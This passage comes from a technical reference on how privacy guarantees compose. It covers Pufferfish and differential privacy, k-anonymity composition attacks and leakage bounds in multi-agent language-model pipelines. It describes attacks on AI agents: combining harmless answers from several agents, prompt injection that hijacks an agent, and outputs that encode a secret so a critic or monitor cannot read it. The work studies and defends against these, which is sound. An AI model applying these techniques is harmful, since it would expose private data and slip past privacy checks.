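Neither output changes the probability that any particular bit is 1, so one run has a Pufferfish ε of 0. But if the database is 1, 0, 1, the first output is the pair (1, 0) and the second is 0. XORing the two values in the pair gives x₂ ⊕ x₃ = 1, and XORing that with the second output gives x₁ = 1. The pair then reveals the other two bits. On average, an observer needs three runs to see both types of output and recover the whole database.

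Fresh coin tosses do not help, because each bit is hidden by the other bits, which stay the same between runs. Those other bits play the role of R in the one-time pad. The outputs are independent given the whole database, but not given only the bit the curator wants to protect. A single run of this algorithm already violates differential privacy, because changing one bit can make a possible output impossible.

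*Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2019) constructs two algorithms that show a similar failure for a privacy definition based on European data protection law. An attacker singles someone out by finding a description that matches exactly one person in the dataset. The first algorithm derives a random-looking key from half of the records and publishes it. The second publishes one person's record encrypted with that key. Each algorithm is secure against singling out on its own, but an attacker with both outputs can decrypt the record and single that person out.

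Adding more priors to a Pufferfish guarantee does not necessarily prevent this. Bai and colleagues give another algorithm that has a finite ε for a range of similar priors but still reveals the secret after an average of three runs. If the set of priors consists of all priors in which the records are independent, Pufferfish becomes differential privacy and composes, but the set no longer describes correlated data.

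They also prove what the algorithms must satisfy for their Pufferfish parameters to add up. For every dataset x in which s₁ is true, there must be weights β₁, β₂, … on the datasets x₁, x₂, … in which s₂ is true. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and for every output y,

P[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Πⱼ P[M(xⱼ) = y]^(βⱼ).

If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, this is an ordinary differential privacy inequality. Bai and colleagues show that, once redundant conditions are removed, only conditions of this form are guaranteed to still hold after the outputs are processed further. A composable version of Pufferfish therefore needs constraints much like those of differential privacy. The proof covers finite sets of datasets and outputs with δ = 0, and Bai and colleagues conjecture a similar result for positive δ.

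### Translating a differential privacy guarantee

Bai and colleagues' repair starts with algorithms that satisfy differential privacy for each entry in a table, and then adds an allowance for correlation. For any secret, the curator sets aside the b entries most closely related to it. The number a(b) bounds how much the secret can change the probability of all the remaining entries, measured as the logarithm of a ratio. An algorithm with parameter ε for each entry then satisfies Pufferfish privacy with

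ε_P = b · ε + a(b).

The first term is group privacy for the b related entries. The second covers weaker correlations with everything else, and the curator can choose the b that gives the smallest total.

For example, suppose a database records whether a person is ill on each day of a year. Each day's status matches the previous day's with probability 0.9 and depends on earlier days only through the previous day's status. A release has ε = 0.05 for each day. Treating all 365 days as one group would give a bound of 365 × 0.05 = 18.25. Bai and colleagues' formula for such a chain gives a(19) = 0.43, so the Pufferfish parameter for any one day's status is at most 19 × 0.05 + 0.43, or about 1.38.

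If the curator publishes a second release with the same ε, the bound for both releases together is 2.33. This is less than 2.76, the sum of the two Pufferfish parameters, because the correlation in the data is the same for both releases, so the total includes a(b) only once.

This method requires a believable model of the correlations. If the true value of a(b) is higher than the curator assumed, the real ε_P can exceed the reported one by up to the difference. Finding the best value can also require searching every way of dividing the entries, although any upper bound on a(b) still gives a valid guarantee.

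Bai and colleagues measure the loss of accuracy on location data from Foursquare, a service where people record the places they visit. The task is to find the three most popular types of place in each country. With ε_P = 0.5, their method identifies the most popular type correctly 79.0% of the time. When they allow for a 20% error in the probabilities of the assumed model, accuracy falls to 42.4%. With ε_P = 1, the same allowance lowers accuracy much less, from 88.5% to 81.8%.

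An earlier Pufferfish method based on Laplace noise reaches only 36.3% at ε_P = 0.5 without the allowance. The comparison favours the new method because it can use the exponential mechanism, which suits questions about the most popular items. Still, the freedom to choose an existing algorithm that fits the question is a real advantage of the translation. The translation helps much less when correlations are both strong and widespread, as in an epidemic, because a(b) then stays high until b covers most of the database.

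### Independently anonymised tables

Some privacy methods, such as k-anonymity, do not define a loss that can be added up. A table is k-anonymous if each person's identifying details, such as age and zip code, match those of at least k − 1 other people in it. The publisher achieves this by making the details less precise, for example by replacing an age of 28 with "under 30". Sensitive values such as diagnoses usually stay exact.

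Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (Adam Smith, not the Smith who introduced min-entropy leakage) show in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) that when two organisations publish such tables about some of the same people, the tables together can reveal private information about them. In their example, Alice's employer knows her age and zip code and knows that she visited two hospitals. Four records in the first hospital's table could be hers, and six in the second's. Only one diagnosis, AIDS, appears in both groups, so the employer learns that she has AIDS.

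They tested this attack on two census datasets, Adult (30,162 people) and IPUMS (70,187 people). From each, they drew two random samples that shared 5,000 people, anonymised the samples separately, and compared the lists of possible occupations for each shared person. The results for k = 5 were as follows.

| Dataset | Exact occupation revealed | Narrowed to four possibilities or fewer |
|---|---|---|
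| Adult | About 12% | Over 60% |
| IPUMS | About 60% | About 95% |

The attack assumes that the adversary can find each person's group. Some anonymisation methods guarantee this. With another method, which replaces the details in each group with averages, a simple guess was right about 70% of the time. Adult has 14 occupation codes and IPUMS has 247, which may partly explain the difference between the datasets, since two long lists drawn from a small set of codes are likely to share several entries.

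Larger groups reduce the risk but make the tables less useful. Ganta and colleagues also tested two stricter rules. ℓ-diversity requires varied sensitive values within each group, and t-closeness requires each group's values to resemble those of the whole table. Both still allowed considerable breaches, because two varied lists may have only one value in common. In IPUMS with k = 10, the average group had 45 people under plain k-anonymity, close to 450 with ℓ-diversity added, and close to 1,300 with t-closeness.

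Ganta and colleagues acknowledge that these methods were not designed for independent releases. A publisher that knows about earlier tables can take them into account, but two hospitals may not know of each other's plans. Differential privacy does not require publishers to coordinate, though it adds noise to statistics that k-anonymity would publish exactly.

### Outputs outside the total

A composition theorem bounds the privacy loss only from the outputs that the curator includes in the sum. Suppose an analyst submits a query that runs for an extra second if Alice has diabetes. The noisy answer may satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0.1, but the answer and the response time together have no finite ε. A query that fails with an error only when it reads Alice's record has the same effect. For the same reason, the sum for a language-model service would need to include any draft tokens that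 a server sees.

The system can make every response take the same time and use a default value whenever the computation on a record fails or takes too long. It must substitute the default for each record separately, before it adds the noise. Otherwise, Alice's record could cause the default to replace the entire answer. With this method, every query takes as long as the time limit, and some answers are less accurate. Alternatively, the system can treat the response time as a second output and add random delays, but the delays then need their own ε, which must hold even for someone who has seen the answer.

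Releases by other data holders are harder to include because the curator may not know they exist. Adding up the holders' values of ε, as in the earlier example of five organisations, requires someone who knows every value. If one holder publishes exact records, there may be no finite total.

Each holder's guarantee still means something in that situation. Ganta and colleagues compare what an adversary concludes after a release with what the same adversary would conclude if the release had left out one person's data. Under ε-differential privacy, the probability the adversary assigns to any statement about the data differs by at most e^ε − 1 between the two cases, whatever else the adversary knows. For ε = 0.1, this is about 10.5 percentage points. A hospital can therefore limit what its own use of Alice's record adds to an adversary's knowledge, even if another hospital has already revealed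 her diagnosis.

A version of the result also holds for (ε, δ)-differential privacy, but it is much weaker. It can fail with probability of order n√δ for a database of n people. With δ = 10⁻⁶, n√δ reaches 1 at around 1,000 people, so a large database needs δ far below 1/n² for the result to be useful.

### The same problem under noninterference

Noninterference can also hold for each component and fail for the pair. Both halves of the one-time pad satisfy it, since neither output's distribution depends on the secret. This cannot happen with deterministic components that share an input, because if each output is the same for every secret, the pair of outputs is also the same.

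Setting ε₁ and ε₂ to 0 in the earlier proof shows that a pair of randomised components satisfies noninterference if the first output is independent of the secret and the second is independent of the secret given the first. When each component satisfies noninterference on its own and uses fresh randomness, the pair does too.

The two approaches differ more when a system nearly meets this condition. Suppose the second component normally encrypts a one-bit secret with its own random bit, but a fault makes it reuse R in 1% of runs, and the observer can't tell which runs these are. Noninterference fails for the pair. With differential privacy, the second output has an ε of about 0.02 for someone who has seen the first, so the theorem gives a total for one run that is also about 0.02. An adversary with an even prior would guess the bit correctly 50.5% of the time. But to use this bound, the designer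 has to know how often the fault occurs.

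## Leakage bounds in systems of language models

A company may give one AI agent its customer list, another its sales records and a third its insurance claims. (An agent here is a language model that can read data and exchange messages.) Each agent can check that its own answers are harmless, but someone who questions all three can combine the answers, which may together reveal private information. Researchers have begun to measure this kind of leakage and apply composition theorems to it.

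### Harmless answers that combine

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example with three agents. One agent's table links customer IDs to names, another's links IDs to purchases, and the third holds insurance claims. An attacker who queries all three learns that John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. The attacker can then infer that John is probably checking himself for heart trouble, which no single agent could have revealed.

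If the IDs are random, the first two tables work like the key and ciphertext of a one-time pad. Neither table on its own depends on who bought what, but together they identify every buyer.

Patil and colleagues built 119 synthetic scenarios, in which an agent has to combine several others' answers to reach either a sensitive conclusion or a harmless one. They gave the attacker a correct plan saying which agent to ask for what, so that poor planning would not hide the leakage. The attacker was always the language model Qwen3-32B. The defenders were Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5, and used one of six defences:

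- **Chain of thought.** The agent reasons step by step but knows only its own data.
- **Sensitive list.** The agent also knows which combinations of facts are sensitive.
- **List and history.** The agent also considers earlier queries.
- **Theory of mind.** The agent estimates what the questioner already knows and is trying to find out.
- **Self-voting.** The agent makes the same decision several times and refuses if any attempt says to refuse.
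- **Consensus.** The agents share their histories of queries and answers and vote on each request. One vote to block is enough.

Each cell below shows the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed, then the percentage of harmless scenarios that succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
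| Sensitive list | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| List and history | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Self-voting | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Consensus | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

With chain of thought alone, the attacker reached the sensitive conclusion 69% of the time against Qwen and 66% against Gemini. Even these figures may overstate how well the defence works. Qwen was counted as blocking 31.1% of the sensitive scenarios, but it also failed in 31.1% of the harmless ones, and Gemini's two failure rates are also equal. The attacker may have failed only for the ordinary reasons that agents fail at multi-step tasks.

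Patil and colleagues conclude that consensus gives the best balance between privacy and usefulness. The average of the two figures supports this for Qwen (78.4) and Gemini (79.8). They report a higher average of 78.7 for self-voting with Qwen, but its two figures actually average 77.3. With GPT-5, a single agent that has the list and the history scores slightly higher than consensus (78.0 compared with 77.2).

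Consensus resembles a privacy filter shared by several data holders, because the agents consider all earlier answers before they release another. But it has no numerical cap on leakage, and a model judges whether the next answer is safe. Every defence except plain chain of thought relies on a list of sensitive combinations, so the results provide little evidence about unlisted combinations. A stronger attacker than Qwen3-32B might infer more from the same answers.

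Leakage also depends on how the agents are connected. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) cites an experiment with six network layouts in which agents leaked more personal information when the network was denser or more centralised, and when the attacker was closer to the target.

### A bound that doubles at every stage

A pipeline of agents is a type of cascade. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) studies pipelines in which every agent has its own secret, such as a confidential policy or a private memory. In the cascades from earlier sections, by contrast, the secret enters only at the first stage.

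Agent i produces its output Oᵢ from the previous output Oᵢ₋₁, its secret Sᵢ and some public input. The designer limits what each output reveals about that agent's own secret:

I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ.

Here εᵢ is a limit on mutual information, not a differential privacy parameter. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri assume that the secrets are independent and that earlier secrets can affect later outputs only through the messages passed along the pipeline. For n agents, they prove that

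I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ) ≤ Σᵢ 2^(n−i) εᵢ.

The first agent's limit is therefore counted 2^(n−1) times and the last agent's once. The paper calls this growth an "amplification effect" inherent in sequential composition, and recommends stricter privacy control at early stages.

The proof has three steps:

1. The chain rule splits the total leakage into one term for each secret, given the earlier ones. The data-processing inequality then allows each agent's own output to replace the final output in its term. The total is therefore at most L₁ + … + Lₙ, where Lᵢ = I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ | S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁).
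2. Because the secrets are independent, Lᵢ equals I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) + I(Sᵢ; S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁ | Oᵢ). The first part is at most εᵢ. The second part allows for outputs that mix several secrets, so that someone who knows the earlier secrets can learn more about Sᵢ.
3. A lemma shows that the second part is at most what the previous output reveals about all the earlier secrets, which is at most L₁ + … + Lᵢ₋₁.

Therefore, Lᵢ ≤ εᵢ + L₁ + … + Lᵢ₋₁. The running total Uᵢ = L₁ + … + Lᵢ then satisfies Uᵢ ≤ 2Uᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ, so each stage doubles the previous bound on the total and adds that stage's limit, εᵢ.

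The theorem is correct, but the doubling comes from counting the same information more than once. Suppose two agents hold random secret bits S₁ and S₂. The first passes S₁ to the second, which outputs S₁ ⊕ S₂. The first output reveals 1 bit about S₁, so ε₁ = 1. The second output on its own reveals nothing about S₂, so ε₂ = 0. The theorem gives a bound of 2 bits, but the final output is a single bit, so it cannot reveal more than 1 bit about anything.

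The proof counts 1 bit for S₁, because the first message reveals it, and another for S₂, because someone who knows S₁ can work out S₂ from the final output. But the final observer never sees the first message, and the final output alone gives no information about S₁.

### The same assumptions give the plain sum

The doubling disappears if the proof separates the last agent's secret first. (The following derivation is this reference's own and does not appear in Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's paper.) The chain rule also allows this split:

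I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ) = I(Oₙ; Sₙ) + I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁ | Sₙ).

The first term is at most εₙ. In the second term, Sₙ is fixed, so the earlier secrets can affect Oₙ only through Oₙ₋₁. The data-processing inequality gives

I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁ | Sₙ) ≤ I(Oₙ₋₁; S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁ | Sₙ) = I(Oₙ₋₁; S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁).

The equality holds because Sₙ is independent of everything that happened before agent n. The right-hand side is the total leakage from a pipeline with one agent fewer. Therefore

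leakage from n agents ≤ εₙ + leakage from the first n − 1 agents.

Repeating the argument back to the first agent gives

I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri use the same data-processing and independence steps to prove their lemma, so the plain sum requires no assumptions beyond those of their theorem. For five agents that each leak at most 0.1 bits, their bound is 31 × 0.1 = 3.1 bits, while the plain sum is 0.5 bits.

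No bound smaller than the sum of the agents' individual leakages is valid for every such pipeline. Suppose each of five agents has a random secret bit, applies randomised response to it, and forwards the result with all the reports it has received. Each report reveals 0.189 bits about its own secret, and the final output contains all five reports, so the total leakage equals the sum, 5 × 0.189 ≈ 0.94 bits. The doubling bound is 5.85 bits, which is more than the 5 bits the secrets contain.

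The secrets don't need to be independent for the sum to hold. If they are correlated, I(Oₙ₋₁; S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁ | Sₙ) equals I(Oₙ₋₁; S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁) minus I(Oₙ₋₁; Sₙ), as long as Oₙ₋₁ depends on Sₙ only through the earlier secrets. This turns the equality in the derivation into an upper bound, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

This affects the advice about early agents. The plain sum counts each agent's limit once, wherever the agent is in the pipeline, so the bound gives no reason to be stricter with the first agent than with later ones. A designer may still have other good reasons to be, for example because more agents will handle the first agent's output.

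Both bounds depend heavily on the assumption that information has no other route through the system. Suppose the first agent sends S₁ ⊕ R, where R is a random string, and the second agent finds R in a shared memory and outputs S₁. The first message alone reveals nothing about S₁, and the second reveals nothing about S₂, so both limits and both bounds can be zero even though the final output is the first agent's secret.

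As with any cascade, the bounds also cover only an observer who sees nothing but the final output.

*AgentLeak* (2026) is a benchmark that records messages between agents and the contents of shared memory as well as final outputs. Audits of final outputs alone missed 41.7% of the privacy violations it recorded. A prototype that sanitised internal messages reduced internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task success fell by 4.7 percentage points.

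### Measuring leakage in a pipeline

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also propose a training method that penalises each agent for leaking its own secret. They tested it on pipelines of two to five agents, using small Qwen and LLaMA models. The tasks were medical questions (MedQA), financial questions (FinQA) and a test of whether agents respect privacy norms (PrivacyLens). The secrets included numerical representations of private prompts and of internal policy settings.

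The table gives their MedQA results for LLaMA-7B. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second for training with the penalty.

| Agents | Average estimated leakage per agent | Attacks that failed | Harmless questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 / 0.06 | 42% / 81% | 95% / 89% |
| 3 | 0.70 / 0.08 | 33% / 78% | 93% / 87% |
| 4 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 26% / 74% | 90% / 84% |
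| 5 | 1.05 / 0.14 | 21% / 70% | 87% / 81% |

The penalty made the attacks that Asif and Mohammadi Amiri tried much less successful, but it lowered accuracy by about six percentage points. They also interpret the rise from 0.49 to 1.05 as confirming the amplification of leakage that their theorem predicts. But the first column is the average of I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) over the agents, whereas the theorem bounds what the final output reveals about all the secrets together.

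The theorem takes the per-agent leakages as given. In the experiment, they were larger in longer pipelines, but this does not show how they combine. Evidence of amplification would require an estimate of the final output's leakage that grows faster than the sum of the per-agent values. The attack results don't provide such an estimate either, because the attacker predicts each agent's secret from that agent's own output.

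The estimates have a second limitation. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri use mutual information neural estimation (MINE), which trains a small neural network called a critic. The critic T assigns a score to each pair of an output and a secret, and the estimate is

(average of T over real pairs) − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs).

The true mutual information is the largest value of this expression over all possible critics. Any particular critic therefore gives a lower bound, apart from sampling error, and a poor critic can give one far below the true value. In an extreme case described in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (Politis and Pappas, 2026), a system leaks 8 bits by outputting a random 8-bit secret, but a critic that scores every pair 0 gives an estimate of 0.

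Training a system against the estimate makes this problem worse. The agents learn to produce outputs in which one critic finds nothing, which they can do by removing the secret or by encoding it in a way the critic can't read. *PASS* (2025) analyses related defences, which train a system against an adversary that tries to predict the secret. It proves that the gap between the true and estimated information is the average divergence between the correct probabilities for the secret and the adversary's. A stronger attacker can exploit the information that the estimate misses.

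Asif and Mohammadi Amiri used a network with two small layers as the critic in their experiments. They also trained a separate probe to predict the secrets, and its accuracy fell towards chance as the penalty increased. This suggests that similar attackers would do poorly, but the probe was also lightweight, so a stronger attacker might still succeed.

A better critic or more data would not turn the estimate into an upper bound. Lower bounds are also limited as evidence of large leaks. According to *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018), no method can guarantee a lower bound above the order of ln N from N samples without assumptions about the distribution. With a million samples, a method can therefore guarantee only on the order of 14 nats of leakage, even if the system leaks thousands.

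A low estimate therefore cannot serve as εᵢ in either composition bound. Adding five estimates of 0.1 bits does not guarantee a total of at most 0.5 bits, because each true value may be higher. A leakage budget needs an upper bound on each amount counted against it, and the system must be able to calculate that bound.

### Charging each token

In *Answer-Only Disclosure*, Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026) calculate a leakage bound for a system of two models. A small model on the user's device reads a private document, and a large model in the cloud sees only what the user has approved, such as the question. The two models write the answer together. The aim is to use the cloud model's abilities without uploading the document.

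The messages between the models can leak more than the answer does. Speculative decoding is one existing way to share the work. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and a large model checks them, keeps the ones it accepts, and replaces the first one it rejects. If the small model has read the private document and the large model runs in the cloud, the guesses may contain private data, and the cloud receives them even if the large model rejects them.

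Yuan and colleagues tested for leakage by hiding a random six-digit code in documents and asking for it. The code never appeared in an answer, but in 5 of 48 sessions all six digits reached the cloud in rejected drafts. Exposure may have been higher, because they did not count sessions in which only some digits leaked.

Other designs have similar gaps. Politis and Pappas re-examined a system in which a client and a server train a model together, and the client adds decoy rows to hide the real ones. Attacks on the client's forward messages stayed within a preset limit. But the client also sent back gradients, which were exactly zero for the decoys, so the server could separate real rows from decoys in every frame the researchers inspected.

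The protocol that Yuan and colleagues propose, ADLER, ensures that the cloud receives nothing beyond the approved view and the answer:

1. The cloud sends its most likely continuation of the answer, together with the probabilities of its 64 most likely tokens at each position.
2. The client chooses each token itself, using these probabilities and its private document.
3. At the first token that differs from the cloud's, or after a fixed number of tokens, the client sends the answer so far, and the cloud continues from there.

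Every message from the client is therefore a prefix of the answer. The cloud could use its own replies and the finished answer to work out where each message ends, so the messages reveal nothing beyond what the answer does. Yuan and colleagues checked the implementation by reconstructing the client's messages from the approved view, the answers and the cloud's replies, and all 57,372 exchanges matched. The guarantee does not cover timing, which can depend on the client's work with the private document.

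The answer itself can still reveal private data, so the client keeps a ledger. At each position, it starts from a public reference distribution p, which depends only on the cloud's reply. It then shifts probability towards tokens that the private document supports:

μ(y) ∝ p(y) · e^(λ·s(y)).

The score s(y) measures how much the client's model favours token y after reading the document. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and λ = 0 leaves the public distribution unchanged. The charge for the token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

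Σᵧ μ(y) · ln( μ(y)/p(y) ),

which is the average privacy loss relative to the public distribution. The client picks the largest λ whose charge fits the remaining budget. Once the budget is spent, it sets λ to 0 and the rest of the answer follows the public distribution.

The charges for a whole answer therefore never exceed the budget β, so by the chain rule, the mutual information between the private document and everything the cloud receives is at most β. Unlike the critic's estimates, this is an upper bound, because the client has the exact probabilities from which it samples. Yuan and colleagues can also use a Rényi divergence as the charge, which makes the ledger a Rényi filter (see the section on privacy budgets).

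Randomised response illustrates the charge. Suppose the public distribution gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 1/2 each, and the client raises the probability of the true answer to 3/4. The charge is ¾ ln 1.5 + ¼ ln 0.5 = 0.131 nats, or 0.189 bits, which is exactly the mutual information from one run.

### Why random drafts break the accounting

The ledger works only because the cloud's suggested continuation is not random. Suppose instead that the cloud samples a draft token from p, and the client accepts or replaces it so that the final token has distribution μ. A charge based on the final token alone would still be 0.131 nats in the example, but the cloud now sees both its draft and the client's choice.

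If the secret is "yes", the client always accepts a draft of "yes" and replaces half of the drafts of "no". If the secret is "no", it does the reverse. A replacement therefore reveals the secret with certainty, and it happens a quarter of the time.

| Draft and final token | Probability if the secret is "yes" | Probability if the secret is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| No, no | 1/4 | 1/2 |
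| No, yes | 1/4 | 0 |
| Yes, no | 0 | 1/4 |

With an even prior, the mutual information rises from 0.131 to 0.216 nats, so more information reaches the cloud than the ledger has recorded. The chance of guessing the secret correctly stays at 75%, but ε rises from ln 3 to infinity.

Yuan and colleagues prove the general result. A client that used no private data would accept every random draft and never replace one, so any positive probability of a replacement makes the divergence from the public process infinite. As with the one-time pad, the extra leakage comes from seeing the draft and the final token together. ADLER avoids this because the public view, the cloud's own randomness and the answer so far already determine the suggested token, so the cloud learns nothing from a disagreement beyond the token the client chose.

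### The cost in accuracy

Yuan and colleagues tested ADLER on 300 school-level arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset. They replaced every number in the cloud's copy with a placeholder, so the cloud could work out a method but not an answer. The cloud model had 7 billion parameters, and the client's model had either 0.5 or 1.5 billion. The table gives the proportion of correct answers when the scoring accepts several answer formats.

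| Method | 0.5B client | 1.5B client |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud model with masked numbers | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Client's model alone | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| ADLER, budget of 16 nats | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| ADLER, no cap | 0.83 (average charge 72 nats) | 0.85 (average charge 52 nats) |
| Program written by the cloud | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Upload of the full problem | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Without a cap on leakage, ADLER reaches an accuracy of 0.83, fairly close to that of uploading the whole problem. Its leakage averages 72 nats per answer, with no fixed limit. With a budget of 16 nats, it is no more accurate than the cloud model with masked numbers, and much less accurate than the client's model on its own. In a single run with the smaller client, accuracy was 0.07 with a budget of 32 nats and 0.53 with 64 nats.

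The charge measures how far the answer is from what the cloud would have written, so an answer charged 72 nats may reveal less than that. For example, if a problem contained four numbers, each equally likely to be any of 100 values, they would hold only 18.4 nats in total. The cloud tends to write placeholders, and replacing one with a numeral can incur a charge even if the cloud could already predict the numeral. The ledger may therefore stop the client from using its document well before the answer has revealed as much as was charged.

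In the program design, the cloud writes a short program that takes the missing numbers as inputs, and the client runs it offline. The client sends nothing back, so the cloud receives only the masked problem. This design reaches an accuracy of 0.69. With the smaller client, ADLER without a cap is 14 percentage points more accurate, but its disclosure budget is unlimited.

With the larger client, the program is only about two points better than the client's model alone. It also suits only tasks that the cloud can turn into a calculation without seeing the private data. The next section covers whether a designer should prefer a strict prohibition to a budget.

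Budgets are easier to meet when answers are short. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, a budget of 16 nats preserved almost all of ADLER's gain over the cloud model when the cloud received only the question. With the smaller client, ADLER scored 0.157 with the budget and 0.158 without it, while the cloud model scored 0.097. However, the client's model alone scored 0.150, so most of the gain was available without contacting the cloud.

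### Several answers about one secret

The budget β applies to one answer. Yuan and colleagues show that budgets add up over a series, so k answers about the same document have a total budget of kβ. They also convert the total into a limit on guessing. If a secret is equally likely to be any of m values, the cloud's probability r of guessing it correctly satisfies

r · ln(r·m) + (1 − r) · ln( (1 − r)/(1 − 1/m) ) ≤ kβ.

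For a six-digit code, m is one million, and a budget of 4 nats for each answer gives the limits in the third column below. The last two columns apply the same budget to stricter measures of leakage. Rényi divergence of order 2 gives a limit of √(e^(kβ)/m), and the largest privacy loss of any output, as in pure differential privacy, gives a limit of e^(kβ)/m.

| Answers | Total budget (nats) | Limit with ADLER's average charge | Limit with Rényi order 2 | Limit with largest privacy loss |
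|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After four answers, the total exceeds ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats, which is enough to reveal the code outright, so the bound no longer gives any protection.

Because the charge is an average, a system could reveal the whole code about a third of the time, and nothing otherwise, and still satisfy the bound. This is why the first answer's limit is as high as 0.34, even though 4 nats is well under a third of 13.8. Smith's program that reveals the entire secret one time in eight shows the same weakness of mutual information. A stricter charge rules out such behaviour, but Yuan and colleagues note that it also makes the answers less useful. Their experiments used only the average charge.

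In the hidden-code test, ADLER never revealed the code in 48 sessions with a budget of either 4 or 16 nats, but revealed it in 46 of 48 sessions without a cap. The 4-nat result is much better than the guaranteed limit. There is no guarantee at 16 nats, so that result shows only that these models did not reveal the code when the researchers asked for it in this way. With no failures in 48 sessions, the true failure rate could still be around 6%.

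To keep the guessing probability below one in a thousand, a user would need to limit total leakage to about 0.006 nats, so the answer could hardly depend on the code at all. A leak of 0.69 nats is enough to reveal a one-bit secret completely. The total for the randomised response in the earlier example would pass that level on the sixth run, when it reaches 0.785 nats.

Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping one ledger for each document instead of starting a new one for each answer. With a total of 4 nats for the document, the limit stays at 0.34 however many questions the user asks. This limit assumes that the secret appears in only one document. If the same code is in a bank statement and an email, two separate ledgers of 4 nats allow a total of 8 nats, and the limit rises to 0.63.

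## Absolute boundaries and leakage budgets for interacting AI models

Instead of tracking a leakage budget, a designer can try to stop private data from reaching outsiders at all. Several recent systems for AI agents attach labels to data and check them before an agent sends anything. The idea goes back to noninterference, but the systems researchers have built guarantee less than noninterference does and depend on exceptions whose size nobody measures.

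### How labels control an agent

In the simplest scheme, each value is either secret or public, and anything computed from a secret value is also secret. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses labels that list who may read each value. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

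Their system, Microsoft's FIDES, also labels data as trusted or untrusted. This is a defence against prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains instructions that hijack the agent. Before the agent uses a tool, a program outside the language model can check two rules:

- The decision to take a consequential action must depend only on trusted data.
- Everyone who will receive the information must be allowed to read it.

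Once an agent has read one untrusted email, its whole conversation is labeled untrusted, and the first rule then blocks many useful actions. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in variables, which the model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents. If the task requires reading the contents, a second model with no tools reads them and puts its answer in another variable.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, divides the work similarly. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one model turns the user's request into a short program, and another extracts values from untrusted content. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. A policy then allows or denies each tool call.

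Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 injected ones. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. With checks, none succeeded against either that agent or FIDES. But when there was no attack, the checks cut the ordinary agent's average task completion across the four test environments from 84% to 42%. FIDES completed 50% under the same kind of checks. These results show how well the checks stop hijacking, but they do not measure how much private data an agent leaks in its normal work.

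### What the labels leave out

Costa and colleagues prove that their checks can enforce explicit secrecy, which stops secret data from flowing directly into public places but does not cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of actions. For example, if an agent reads a patient's file and then books an appointment with a cardiologist, the booking suggests a heart problem. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive, because once an agent had used a tool that may read secrets, it could no longer use any tool that may write public data.

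Explicit secrecy can leave a large amount of leakage uncounted. If an observer sees which of eight tools an agent uses at each of ten steps, there are 8¹⁰ possible sequences, so the choice of tools can carry 30 bits, more than the 20 needed for a six-digit code.

### Approved exceptions

Most useful agents have to reveal something private. For example, an agent that arranges a meeting must say when its user is free. Declassification is an approved exception that lets secret data, or something computed from it, go to a recipient the labels would otherwise exclude.

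*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) allows exceptions to its formal guarantee of noninterference. One operation lets a program treat untrusted data as trusted. This deliberately weakens noninterference for trust but preserves it for confidentiality, and declassification does the reverse.

*Agent libOS* (2026) explains that researchers classify declassification rules by what information the system releases, who may release it, and where and when the release may happen. Its system ties each approval to one recipient and one exact message, and the agent can use the approval only once. This strict rule does not limit the total information in a series of approved messages, and the system cannot control what the recipient does next.

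FIDES ranks types of output by how much information they can carry, so a policy can release a yes-or-no answer but block free text. However, combining two yes-or-no values gives a value with the same label, even though the pair can carry 2 bits. A series of 128 such answers could reveal a 128-bit key. Costa and colleagues note that a policy can also examine the agent's past actions, so a designer could add a counter to serve as a leakage budget.

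### Measured leakage with labels

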